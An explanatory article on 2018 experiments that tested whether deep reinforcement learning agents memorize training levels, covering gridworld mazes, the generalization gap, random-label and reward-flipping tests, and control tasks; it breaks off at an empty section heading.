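# Random-maze experiments that showed memorization in deep reinforcement learning agents

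## Agents, levels and the random-label test

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, which in research is nearly always a simulator, such as a video game, a model of a robot arm or a maze. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. By 2018 such agents could play Atari games and find their way through three-dimensional mazes, and researchers commonly reported agents' scores in the same environment they had trained in.

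That practice doesn't show whether an agent that collects every reward in a maze has learned to get around mazes in general or has learned only that one maze. In 2018 several groups tried to find out by training agents on a fixed set of randomly generated mazes and testing them on new mazes from the same generator. Agents trained on few mazes often earned close to the maximum reward in training but did badly on the new ones. Researchers usually call this memorization, meaning that the high training reward depends on facts about the particular training mazes and does not carry over to others. Part of the method came from image classification, where researchers had already found a way to measure how much a network can memorize.

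### The learning loop

The simulator runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives a state, picks an action, and gets back the next state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run of these steps, and it ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, for example by finding the goal or running out of time. The simulator then starts over. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input and outputs a probability for each available action.

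An agent may observe less than the full state. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could then come from many places, each requiring a different action.

The return is the sum of the rewards. During training, algorithms usually discount it, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting slightly favors earlier rewards. The plain sum is easier to interpret when evaluating a trained agent, so "episode return" here means the undiscounted sum over one episode.

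Many of these agents learn by an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second output, often of the same network, that predicts the future return from the current state. Training makes an action more probable in a state if it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less probable if it leads to a lower one. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version called A3C, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and update one shared set of network weights. They tested it on randomly generated 3D mazes, among other tasks, and concluded that it had learned general strategies for exploring them. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same algorithm on small gridworld mazes to find out how much its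 success depended on the mazes it had trained on.

### Seeds and levels

A computer program that generates "random" mazes is deterministic. It computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and uses that sequence to place the walls and objects. The same seed always produces the same maze. Researchers call each such maze or layout a level, a term taken from video games. In the gridworld study, each level's identifying number is its seed.

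An experimenter defines a training set by listing seeds. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) describes the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with generated levels, as training on a fixed list of 200 seeds and testing on the full range. The survey calls this setup a contextual Markov decision process. The "context", here the seed, stays constant within an episode but may change between episodes.

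An agent trained on ten seeds sees only ten mazes, however many the generator can produce. Over a million episodes it would play each one about 100,000 times. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) argued that a simulator is a finite, deterministic program whose only noise comes from the seed, so with a fixed seed and enough data the learner will use up the noise and "memorization is inevitable." (The first author is Amy Zhang; Chiyuan Zhang led the gridworld study.) Their claim is hard to dispute for one seed. Whether it holds for a longer list has to be tested, and in some of their own experiments about ten seeds were enough for good results on new seeds, though the tasks were simple.

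An agent trained on a single level hardly needs to observe it, because a fixed sequence of moves that once reached the goal will reach it again. With several training levels, the agent has to identify which one it is in before it can use what it has learned about that level. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and should reject the defective ones. The agent could learn that three objects on the line mean it is in level 1, where it should reject the triangle. This rule works perfectly on the training levels but is useless on a new level that happens to have three objects.

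There is some evidence that trained networks do learn this sort of thing. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Raileanu and Fergus compared the predictions of a standard agent's critic for the opening views of two levels. The views were equivalent in everything that mattered to the game, yet the predictions were far apart. Since nothing in the opening view reveals how long the level will be, they inferred that the agent had memorized each level's length and told the levels apart by incidental features such as the background. This evidence concerns the critic, however, which does not choose the actions. Garcin and colleagues measured how easily the current training level can be inferred from the internal features of the actor and of the critic. In agents trained on Procgen, giving the two separate networks instead of a shared one reduced this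 information by 20% in the actor and increased it by 35% in the critic. Knowing the level seems to help more with predicting returns than with choosing actions. The measure cannot detect memorization in agents trained on a single level, where memorizing is easiest, because there is no level identity to infer.

### The generalization gap

None of this is visible from the training score. The remedy is a second list of seeds that the agent never trains on, and the quantity of interest is the difference between the two averages. Write R(s) for the return that the finished policy earns on the level with seed s. With N training seeds s₁ … s_N and M test seeds t₁ … t_M, the generalization gap is

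G = (1/N) · [R(s₁) + … + R(s_N)] − (1/M) · [R(t₁) + … + R(t_M)]

Amy Zhang and colleagues used this definition with M fixed at 100. (For classifiers the order is reversed, test minus training, because there one counts errors and fewer is better.)

Suppose an agent earns 10, 10, 8 and 10 on its four training mazes, an average of 9.5. On five new mazes it earns 10, 2, 0, 6 and 2, an average of 4, so the gap is 5.5. The agent got a perfect score on one of the new mazes. With only five mazes, a few lucky or unlucky draws can change the average a lot, which is why testing on a hundred is better.

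A small gap is not in itself a good result, because an agent that wanders at random and earns 1 on every level has a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues make this point in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return. The training and test levels also have to come from the same generator with the same settings. Otherwise, the gap may just reflect harder test levels.

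A large gap between training and test performance also does not measure how much the network could have memorized if it had to. Measuring that requires training data that can only be memorized.

### Fitting random labels

An image classifier learns from pictures with labels attached ("cat", "truck") and has to label new pictures. The networks that do this well often have far more adjustable parameters than there are training pictures, even though textbook theory suggests that such a network will store its training set and fail on anything else. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether these networks do well on new pictures because they are unable to memorize.

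In the random-label test, researchers replaced every label in a standard data set with one drawn at random. A picture of a cat might be labeled "truck", and it kept that label throughout training. They then trained the usual networks with the usual settings. Because the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures, the networks could only memorize them, and one might expect training to stall or at least slow down badly.

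It did neither. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, so that guessing gets 10% right. The following accuracies, in percent, are for networks trained without any regularizer, that is, without any of the standard devices against overfitting:

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
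|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The training columns alone do not show whether a network recognizes most new pictures or is only guessing. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks could even fit images made of random pixels, and they started to converge on those sooner than on real pictures with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of cats do.

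The result also held on the much larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. With random labels, a full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. Nobody had tuned the settings for the random labels, so the network might have reached a higher training accuracy with tuning.

A theorem in the paper makes this less surprising. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with the pictures cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.65 million. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and the experiments show that ordinary training finds them.

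The experiments also covered the range between true and random labels by replacing each picture's label with a random class with probability p, independently of the other pictures. At every value of p, the networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, including the wrong labels. Test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing. So a network trained on half-corrupted labels both learns whatever pattern is left and memorizes the exceptions. Similarly, an agent in the mazes could well have some general skill and some knowledge of individual levels.

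Practitioners usually train networks with regularizers. The common ones are weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures, such as randomly cropped ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization "is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new data.

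The networks do well without regularization, which supports the claim that it is not necessary. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84% with all regularizers and 59.80% with none, but 59.80% is still about 600 times better than guessing. The claim that regularization is not sufficient is based on evidence that regularized networks can memorize too. With dropout and weight decay switched on, Inception still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. The random-label runs with published figures all left data augmentation off, even though it was the regularizer that helped most on true labels. The claim of insufficiency is therefore well supported for weight decay and dropout, but more or less untested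 for augmentation.

The random-label test measures capacity. It shows that a network can memorize a data set of a given size, but by itself it does not show that the same network did so when the labels were true. Researchers came to treat the question of why one network reaches such different solutions with true and random labels as a question about inductive bias, the tendency of a network or learning method to favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well.

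### What to randomize when there are no labels

An agent in a maze gets no labels telling it the correct move. It gets a reward for the move it made and isn't told what the other moves would have earned. Amy Zhang and colleagues remarked that the random-label test "does not extend directly to the RL setting", so anyone who wants an equivalent test for RL has to decide which part of the environment to randomize.

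It is not obvious what counts as one training example in reinforcement learning. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues noted in the gridworld study that reinforcement learning networks tend to be smaller than image classifiers, while an agent can pass through many more distinct states than there are pictures in an image data set. If each state is an example, the network may have too little capacity to memorize them all, and overfitting should be a minor concern. But overfitting is a serious concern if each level is an example, because ten levels are a tiny data set.

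Both groups randomized the reward, which is the nearest thing to a label because it is the only signal that separates good behaviour from bad. In the mazes, this meant reversing the sign of each object's reward with some probability. An experimenter could in principle replace the agent's observations with noise instead, which would be the counterpart of the random pixels, but scrambling the walls would achieve nothing because they are already random. Rewards are not an exact substitute for labels, because changing a reward also changes where the agent goes and therefore which states it learns from, whereas a false label leaves the pictures unchanged. The random rewards must stay the same each time the agent returns to a level, as the random labels did on each pass through the data, because the agent could not memorize rewards that were redrawn every episode.

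## Gridworld mazes with 10 to 10,000 training levels

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues first ran a simpler experiment, without randomized rewards. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and compared the agents' return on those mazes with their return on new mazes from the same generator. They released the study as a preprint in April 2018, and Google's publications page lists it as one.

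### The mazes

The mazes are small square grids seen from above. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. The easiest version, BASIC, is an empty room of 9 by 9 squares, and only the positions of the objects and the agent differ from level to level. BLOCKS is a 13 by 13 room with eight single-square obstacles in random places. TUNNEL is the same size as BLOCKS, but random inner walls divide it into corridors. These can be long, which makes TUNNEL the hardest of the three to navigate.

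Every maze holds five objects. A red and a blue diamond are worth +1 each, and a bomb and a "thunder" symbol are worth −1 each. The fifth is a key worth 0.1, and taking it ends the episode. If the agent hasn't taken the key within 200 steps, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Walking into a wall or an obstacle carries a penalty of 0.01, while ordinary moves carry none. The generator only produces mazes in which the agent can reach both diamonds and the key.

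The best possible return is therefore 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1. An agent that goes straight to the key and touches nothing else gets 0.1. One that takes both diamonds but never the key gets 2 − 1 = 1, and one that stands still for 200 steps gets −1. An untrained agent that moves at random tends to run out of time, so its expected return is negative.

Moves carry no penalty, so the return does not measure how direct the agent's route was. In one episode shown by Zhang and colleagues, an agent in a TUNNEL maze had both diamonds after about 25 steps, then wandered for about 25 more before taking the key. It still received the full return of 2.1.

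The agent sees the whole maze at every step. Its input is a stack of grids, called channels, that separately mark the walls, the position of each object and the agent's own position. The positions of five objects are usually enough to tell one level from another, so the agent can in principle recognize a training level from the first observation. An agent with a first-person view might have to explore before it could tell where it was. Memorizing levels is therefore about as easy in this gridworld as it can be, except when training on a single level.

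### A test worker alongside the training workers

Zhang and colleagues reserved one pool of level numbers for training and a separate pool for testing. After each episode, the simulator loaded another maze from the pool in use.

Mnih and colleagues instead gave the agent a new random 3D maze in every episode, so its training score already measured how well it did on mazes it hadn't seen before. This design can show that an agent learns to explore mazes in general, but it can't show how many mazes the agent needs to learn this.

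The gridworld agents learned with A3C, using four workers, or parallel copies of the agent that shared one set of weights. Every 15 steps, or sooner if the episode ended, each worker computed a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, and applied it without waiting for the others. The training objective also included an entropy term, which favors policies that keep some probability on several actions. Mnih and colleagues found that this kept agents from settling too early on a poor, fixed policy.

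Zhang and colleagues added a fifth worker, the test worker, which plays with the current weights like the others but only on levels from the test pool. It computes no gradients, so nothing that happens in the test levels can influence the policy. Its results also give a test curve alongside the training curve for the whole of training, whereas a single test at the end would give only one number. Image classification researchers had plotted such pairs of curves for years, but reinforcement learning experiments usually had no separate test stage.

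### Returns on old and new mazes

The agents with convolutional networks reached the maximum return on their training levels whatever the size of the training set. Their test return depended heavily on it. The following figures are for BASIC, with the generalization gap worked out from the two averages:

| Training levels | Training return | Test return | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
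| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

With ten training levels, the agents did worse on new mazes than an agent that simply walks to the key. This is surprising in an empty room, where a short rule solves every level: collect the diamonds, avoid the bomb and the thunder symbol, then take the key. Ten levels were apparently too few for the network to learn that rule, although it did learn to earn the maximum reward on those ten.

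The average of 1.2 for 100 levels is harder to interpret because different behaviors could produce similar averages. Agents would average about 1 if they nearly always took both diamonds and then ran out of time, or if they solved half of the new mazes perfectly and got roughly nothing in the rest.

With 10,000 training levels, recognition of familiar levels can't explain the agent's 2.1 on new mazes. A BASIC room contains five objects and the agent. Even if the outer ring of the room's 81 squares is wall, 49 squares remain, which allow 49 · 48 · 47 · 46 · 45 · 44 arrangements, or about ten billion. The training levels cover about one in a million of these, so the agent will practically never meet one of them again in the test pool. It must have learned something that applies to arrangements it has not seen.

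Harder mazes required more training levels. Zhang and colleagues report that BASIC needed 100 levels and TUNNEL more than 1,000. They considered the number sufficient when the agent's return on new mazes came close to its return on the training mazes, replayed with some added randomness. The figure for BASIC seems too optimistic, since their own table lists a return of 1.2 on new mazes and 2.1 on training mazes at 100 levels. That TUNNEL needs more levels than BASIC is more believable than the exact numbers. An agent in a TUNNEL maze has to find its way around walls that differ in every level, so ten or a hundred levels cover much less of what it will meet than they do in BASIC.

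The size of the gap may also depend on when the experimenter stops training. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent with a finite set of training levels eventually meets the same ones again, and could start to overfit as training continues. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) cites evidence that the number of training steps can also change how algorithms rank. Experimenters could stop each maze agent at its best test return, but they would then be using the test levels to select the agent, and would need a third pool of levels to score it fairly.

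Zhang and colleagues also published the paths of individual agents, including one trained on ten TUNNEL levels. In a training level, it went around the walls without major detours and earned the full return in about 30 steps. In a new maze, it collected a diamond near its starting point but never left that corner. By the end of the episode, before the time penalty was applied, its running total had fallen from 1.00 to 0.52, which corresponds to 48 attempts to walk into a wall.

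Zhang and colleagues describe what such an agent has learned as a "soft" lookup table. A strict lookup table would store one action for each exact situation, but this agent can stray a square or two from its usual path in a familiar maze and still recover. They chose the printed mazes by hand and warn that a single path can turn out well or badly by chance. The paths illustrate the averages and make it plausible that the ten-level agent had not learned how walls work, but they can't show how common this behavior is.

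### Reporting three agents out of twenty

Zhang and colleagues trained 20 agents for every setting, and each return in the table is the average for the three agents with the highest training returns. For each agent, they randomly drew one of five network designs with two to five convolutional layers, along with a learning rate (the size of each weight update) and a weight for the entropy term.

They wanted to filter out runs that failed completely because of unlucky initial weights, which sometimes happens in reinforcement learning. The wide range of learning rates, drawn on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.05, probably caused failures too. Mnih and colleagues had used 0.0001 to 0.01 for a similar comparison on Atari games, and slightly under half of the draws in the maze study would fall outside that range. Reporting only the best runs was common at the time, and Mnih and colleagues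 had also done so, averaging the best 5 of 50.

The trouble with picking winners is that some of them win by luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the problem. Let h be one configuration, meaning one choice of network and settings, and let Ḡ_h be the average return measured for it in a limited number of runs. Then

E[max_h Ḡ_h] ≥ max_h E[Ḡ_h]

On average, the best measured result is at least as high as the true performance of the best configuration, and usually higher. Suppose that 20 configurations all have a true return of 1.0 and that the measurements follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 0.2. The top three would then average about 1.3, even though they are no better than the rest. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that this bias grows with the number of configurations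 and shrinks with the number of runs for each. The maze study had 20 configurations with one run each, which is close to the worst case.

Researchers disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to report only the best runs. *Introspective Experience Replay* (2022) defends the practice for small numbers of runs. If some runs fail outright, the average mostly reflects how many happened to fail, and the best three of five may identify the better algorithm more reliably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) rejects taking the maximum over runs, even when the justification is that a practitioner would also train several agents and keep the best. Someone who works that way should count the whole batch as one run of the method and repeat the batch, because the maximum of one batch is a single measurement.

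The objection is sound for comparisons of algorithms, but the maze experiment tests whether an agent that has mastered its training levels can also play new ones, which requires leaving out agents that never mastered them. Luck can hardly have inflated the training returns either, because the maximum return is 2.1, and an average of 2.1 means that nearly every episode was perfect. The ranking did not use test returns, so a lucky test result did not improve an agent's chances of selection.

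Reporting only the top three of 20 agents hides how often training succeeds. The average over all 20 would probably be lower on both old and new mazes, but the table doesn't show by how much. The selection may also have favored agents that generalize poorly. An agent trained with a strong entropy term keeps making some random moves, so it occasionally steps on a bomb and drops in the ranking. But Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a stronger entropy term could raise the return on new levels of a platform game. If the same holds in the mazes, some of the discarded agents would have had a smaller gap between old and new mazes than the reported ones.

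Another weakness is that each training-set size had its own 20 draws. The best three agents for 10 levels may have had different networks and learning rates from the best three for 10,000, so the rows may differ in more than the number of levels. In the platform game, changing only the convolutional network clearly changed the test return for the same number of levels. Still, such differences seem unlikely to explain a rise from −0.1 to 2.1, and densely connected networks showed a similar rise in the same mazes.

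Small differences are less reliable, because the table has no measure of spread and three agents is a small sample. A second batch with larger convolutional networks averaged −0.3 and 1.4 on new mazes, compared with −0.1 and 1.2 for the first batch, which gives a rough idea of how much the figures can vary. The difference between 2.0 and 2.1 may be due to chance. Cobbe and colleagues repeated their main experiment five times, drew new training levels each time, and plotted the standard deviation. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, recommend choosing the settings with one group of random seeds and measuring performance with another. For the mazes, that would have meant retraining the three winners from new initial weights.

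The 200-step limit affects the figures too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* compares limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps in a simple control task and finds that short limits can make an algorithm look better and less variable than it is. In the mazes, a short limit could instead make an agent look worse, because a lost agent with more time might find the key by chance and avoid the penalty. It might also just hit more walls. The −0.1 is therefore specific to this limit, but a different limit would hardly affect the results of agents that finish a maze in 30 or 50 steps.

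### One algorithm and one family of mazes

All of the agents learned by A3C. Their results show that a standard agent can earn the maximum reward on its training levels and fail on new ones, but they do not establish how many levels other agents need, because that depends on how an agent learns. *Latent learning* (2025) offers a comparison from another gridworld, where some agents learned by reinforcement and others by behavior cloning, which means copying an expert's moves. The cloning experiments used 100 maps and the reinforcement learning experiments used 3,072. When the researchers cut the number of reinforcement learning maps to 100, test performance dropped sharply. They suspect that the two methods have different inductive biases, but the two versions of the task also represented the maze differently, so the cause is uncertain.

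Agents also fail on new levels outside these mazes. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level but often below a random policy on others. Training on four levels helped only marginally. A number of levels that is enough in one game may not be enough in another, and Cobbe and colleagues still found overfitting with thousands of levels.

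The test levels also came from the same generator as the training levels. The definition of the generalization gap requires this, but it means a small gap doesn't show that an agent can handle other kinds of maze. An agent that earns 2.1 in new BASIC rooms can handle BASIC rooms, but it may never have had to walk around a wall. To learn whether its skill extends further, an experimenter has to train on one generator and test on another. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) does this for navigation. It trains four policies on one map generator each and a fifth on all four, then tests each policy on 1,000 maps from every generator.

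## Randomized rewards in mazes and control tasks

In BASIC, agents trained on 1,000 levels did almost as well in new mazes as in the training mazes. Their networks may have been too small to memorize 1,000 levels, so that the agents could earn the full return only by learning the general rule, or the agents may have learned the rule even though their networks could have memorized the levels. To test this, Zhang and colleagues removed the rule by reversing the objects' rewards at random, much as the random-label experiments had replaced the labels of pictures. They then measured how much return the agents could still earn.

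### How reward flipping works

The usual rewards are +1 for each diamond, −1 each for the bomb and the thunder symbol, and 0.1 for the key. The simulator reverses the sign of each object's reward separately, with probability p, so a diamond may give −1 and a bomb +1. The level's seed determines these flips as well as the layout, so the rewards are the same every time the agent plays that level. The flips don't change how the objects look. The agent can learn a bomb's reward by stepping on it, but this helps the next time only if it recognizes the level.

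Flipping the signs of rewards also changes the best possible return in a level. It is 4.1 if all five rewards are positive, and 1.1 if only one diamond and the key have positive rewards. Averages over such levels would be hard to compare, so Zhang and colleagues scaled the rewards in each level to bring the best possible return back to 2.1. Scaling can't do this if all five rewards are negative, so in that case they drew the signs again. They did not change the rewards in the test levels, where diamonds always give positive rewards and bombs always give negative ones.

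If only the bomb's reward is flipped in a level, the rewards are +1, +1, +1, −1 and 0.1. The best possible return is 3.1, so the scale factor is 2.1/3.1, or about 0.68. An agent that knows the level takes both diamonds, the bomb and the key, and earns 3.1 · 0.68 = 2.1. An agent that follows the original rule avoids the bomb and earns 2.1 · 0.68, or about 1.42.

The original rule does much worse if a diamond has flipped instead. The best possible return is then 1.1, so the factor is 1.91. An agent that takes both diamonds and the key gets 1.91 − 1.91 + 0.19 = 0.19. Walking into a bad object therefore lowers the return far more than missing a good one, and the scaling makes mistakes lower it most in levels with few good objects. If only the key is positive, the factor reaches its maximum of 21. Zhang and colleagues clipped rewards to between −2 and 2 in training, which limits the effect of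 such levels.

The sign of the key's reward hardly matters. The agent should take the key even if doing so brings a small penalty, because running out of time brings a penalty of 1. To play a flipped level perfectly, the agent must act on the correct signs of the other four objects.

Before scaling, an object with reward r is worth (1 − 2p) · r on average over many levels. At p = 0.2, a diamond is still worth 0.6 on average, so it makes sense to take diamonds. At p = 0.5, the average is zero, and no general rule about diamonds or bombs helps. An agent that cannot recognize levels would then do best by going straight to the key, and by a rough calculation its average return would be less than 0.1. Any return well above that at p = 0.5 must come from information about particular levels.

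### How much there is to memorize

A rough calculation illustrates how much information there is to memorize. At p = 0.5, each sign is a coin toss and carries one bit. With four signs per level, 1,000 levels contain about 4,000 bits and 10,000 levels about 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. (Redrawing the all-negative levels lowers these figures slightly.) By comparison, a random CIFAR-10 label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the 50,000 labels that the image classifiers fitted contain about 166,000 bits.

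For other values of p, the information per sign is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.72 bits at p = 0.2 and 0.97 bits at p = 0.4, so levels flipped with p = 0.4 are nearly as hard to memorize as completely random ones. The count covers only the signs, but a network must also tell the levels apart and find a route between the objects.

### What the agents fitted

The following returns are for agents with convolutional networks in BASIC. As before, each is an average over the three of 20 agents with the highest training returns. This is suitable for testing whether such networks can fit random rewards at all.

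| Training levels | p = 0.2: training | p = 0.2: test | p = 0.4: training | p = 0.4: test | p = 0.5: training | p = 0.5: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −0.8 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With completely random signs, the agents still earned the maximum training return on 10 and 100 levels and 2.0 on 1,000 levels, where they had stored nearly all of the roughly 4,000 bits. After training on 1,000 levels with random signs, they earned −0.1 in new mazes, while agents trained on 1,000 regular levels earned 2.1 in training and 2.0 in new mazes. The networks were large enough to memorize 1,000 levels, so limited capacity cannot explain why the agents trained on regular levels learned a rule that works in new mazes.

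On 10,000 random levels the training return fell to 1.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the networks. Training that was too slow or too short could produce the same return, but larger networks fitted more of the 10,000 levels, which favors their explanation. Despite the lower average, the agents must have memorized a good deal more in total than the contents of 1,000 levels. An agent that played 57% of the levels perfectly and earned nothing on the rest would average 1.2, and it would have memorized 5,700 levels. The actual agents probably memorized many levels only in part, with some signs right and others wrong.

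The results for p = 0.2 and 10,000 levels look quite different. The agents earned 1.6 in training and 1.5 on the test levels. Most objects keep their usual sign, and the agents evidently learned that diamonds tend to be good and bombs bad. The gap of 0.1 is not a fair measure of memorization here, because the training and test levels no longer have the same rewards. An agent that always followed the original rule would earn 2.1 on the test levels. On the training levels it would average only about 1.1, by a rough calculation that includes the clipping, because all four objects have their usual signs in just 0.8⁴, or 41%, of them. The trained agents earned more than 1.1 in training, so they must have memorized something about individual levels. They also earned less than 2.1 on the test levels, because the noise had impaired what they learned about diamonds and bombs in general. Image classifiers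 trained on partly corrupted labels showed the same mixture of memorization and impaired general learning.

Agents trained on 10,000 levels at p = 0.4, where 40% of the signs are wrong, still learned some of the weak pattern that remained, earning 0.5 in new mazes compared with −0.1 at p = 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in the larger mazes with obstacles and corridors. Agents trained on few levels again came close to the maximum training return at every value of p. As the number of levels grew, the training return dropped sooner than in BASIC, most clearly in TUNNEL. Agents trained on 10,000 heavily randomized TUNNEL levels still earned a clearly positive training return, whereas an untrained agent would earn a negative one.

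### An agent that memorized the rewards and learned to navigate

High training return at p = 0.5 proves that an agent has memorized which objects are good in which level, but the agent may also have learned other things. Zhang and colleagues examined the paths of an agent they call Agent-3, which was trained on 1,000 levels with completely random rewards. In the level they show, the signs happen to be exactly reversed, so both diamonds give a reward of −1, while the bomb and the thunder symbol give +1.

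They disturbed Agent-3 in two ways. In one episode, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen. One repeat pushed the agent onto a diamond, and it lost a point, but it then collected both good objects and headed for the key. In another episode, they started the agent in an unfamiliar place in the same level. It again reached the bomb and the thunder symbol and avoided the diamonds, and within 50 steps it was heading for the key with a running total of 2.0.

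A stored list of moves would have been useless from the new starting place, so Agent-3 had apparently learned how to reach its target objects from anywhere in a maze and had memorized only which objects to target. The agent trained on ten regular TUNNEL levels navigated less well, even though its rewards had followed a rule. In a new maze, it never got out of its corner.

These are two hand-picked episodes in a single level, but the averages in BASIC are consistent with them. Suppose an agent in a new maze takes good and bad objects equally often, so that they cancel out, and reaches the key in a share q of its episodes. If it never walks into a wall, its average return is 0.1 · q − 1 · (1 − q). The −0.6 of the agents trained on 10 or 100 random levels then corresponds to reaching the key in about a third of new mazes, and the −0.1 of the agents trained on 1,000 or 10,000 corresponds to about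 four-fifths. The agents surely didn't fit these assumptions exactly, but with more training levels they seem to have become better at finishing an episode without learning what a diamond is worth.

This makes sense because flipping rewards doesn't change the other rules of the maze. Walls still block the agent, the "right" action still moves it right, and the key still ends the episode. These rules hold in every level, and a thousand levels give the agent plenty of opportunity to learn them.

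Image classifiers can also learn something useful from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then on 25,000 different pictures with either true labels or new random ones. In some settings, the network learned the second set faster than a network that started from scratch. Training on random labels tends to make the weights larger, which can itself speed up later learning. To control for this, they scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, and the advantage remained.

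They trace part of it to the first layer, whose weights line up with the directions in which small patches of the pictures vary most. They prove that training on random labels produces this alignment on average for idealized inputs that follow a bell curve. They also observed it in experiments with real pictures, under both random and true labels. In other settings, the first stage slowed the second because the later layers had become too specialized in the false labels. Final accuracy on new pictures was lower in both examples they show, even where training had been faster.

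The parallel with Agent-3 is loose because reward flipping randomizes much less of the problem than random labels do. A flipped maze keeps most of the original task, while a network trained on random labels can learn only the statistics of the images, since nothing else in its task has a pattern. Agent-3's ability to navigate is therefore easier to explain than faster training after random labels.

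### Control tasks: how many seeds were enough

Two months after the gridworld study, in June 2018, Amy Zhang and colleagues published a similar investigation of control tasks, where the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. In Cartpole, for example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the agent earns 1 for every step until the episode ends. The seed sets the starting state and, in some tasks, the position of a goal, rather than generating a maze.

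They first varied the number of training seeds with the rewards intact. In Cartpole, they saw no overfitting, even with one seed, when the agent received the four numbers, but it clearly overfitted when it received images of the cart and pole. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, it overfitted with few seeds in both versions.

In Thrower, a simulated arm has to throw a ball into a box, and the seed determines where the box is. Returns are negative, and closer to zero is better. Agents trained on one seed averaged −101.1 over 100 test seeds, those trained on two averaged −74.6, and those trained on five averaged −52.8. Training on more seeds than that made little difference, with averages of −53.7 for ten seeds and −49.7 for a hundred.

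This result no longer held after a small change to the task. With five boxes in random places and a number in the state to indicate the right one, agents still overfitted with 100 training seeds. When they trained on a single seed, their return on test seeds rose a little and then fell. The number of levels an agent needs evidently depends on how much can vary between levels, as it did in the step from BASIC to TUNNEL.

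Amy Zhang and colleagues also tried agents that learned to predict the next state and reward in addition to choosing actions. With few seeds, these agents overfitted more than the ordinary ones, although some researchers had expected such agents to be more robust. A gap appeared in Reacher, an arm-control task where the ordinary agents had shown none, and the gap in Thrower grew.

### Rewards randomized by bins

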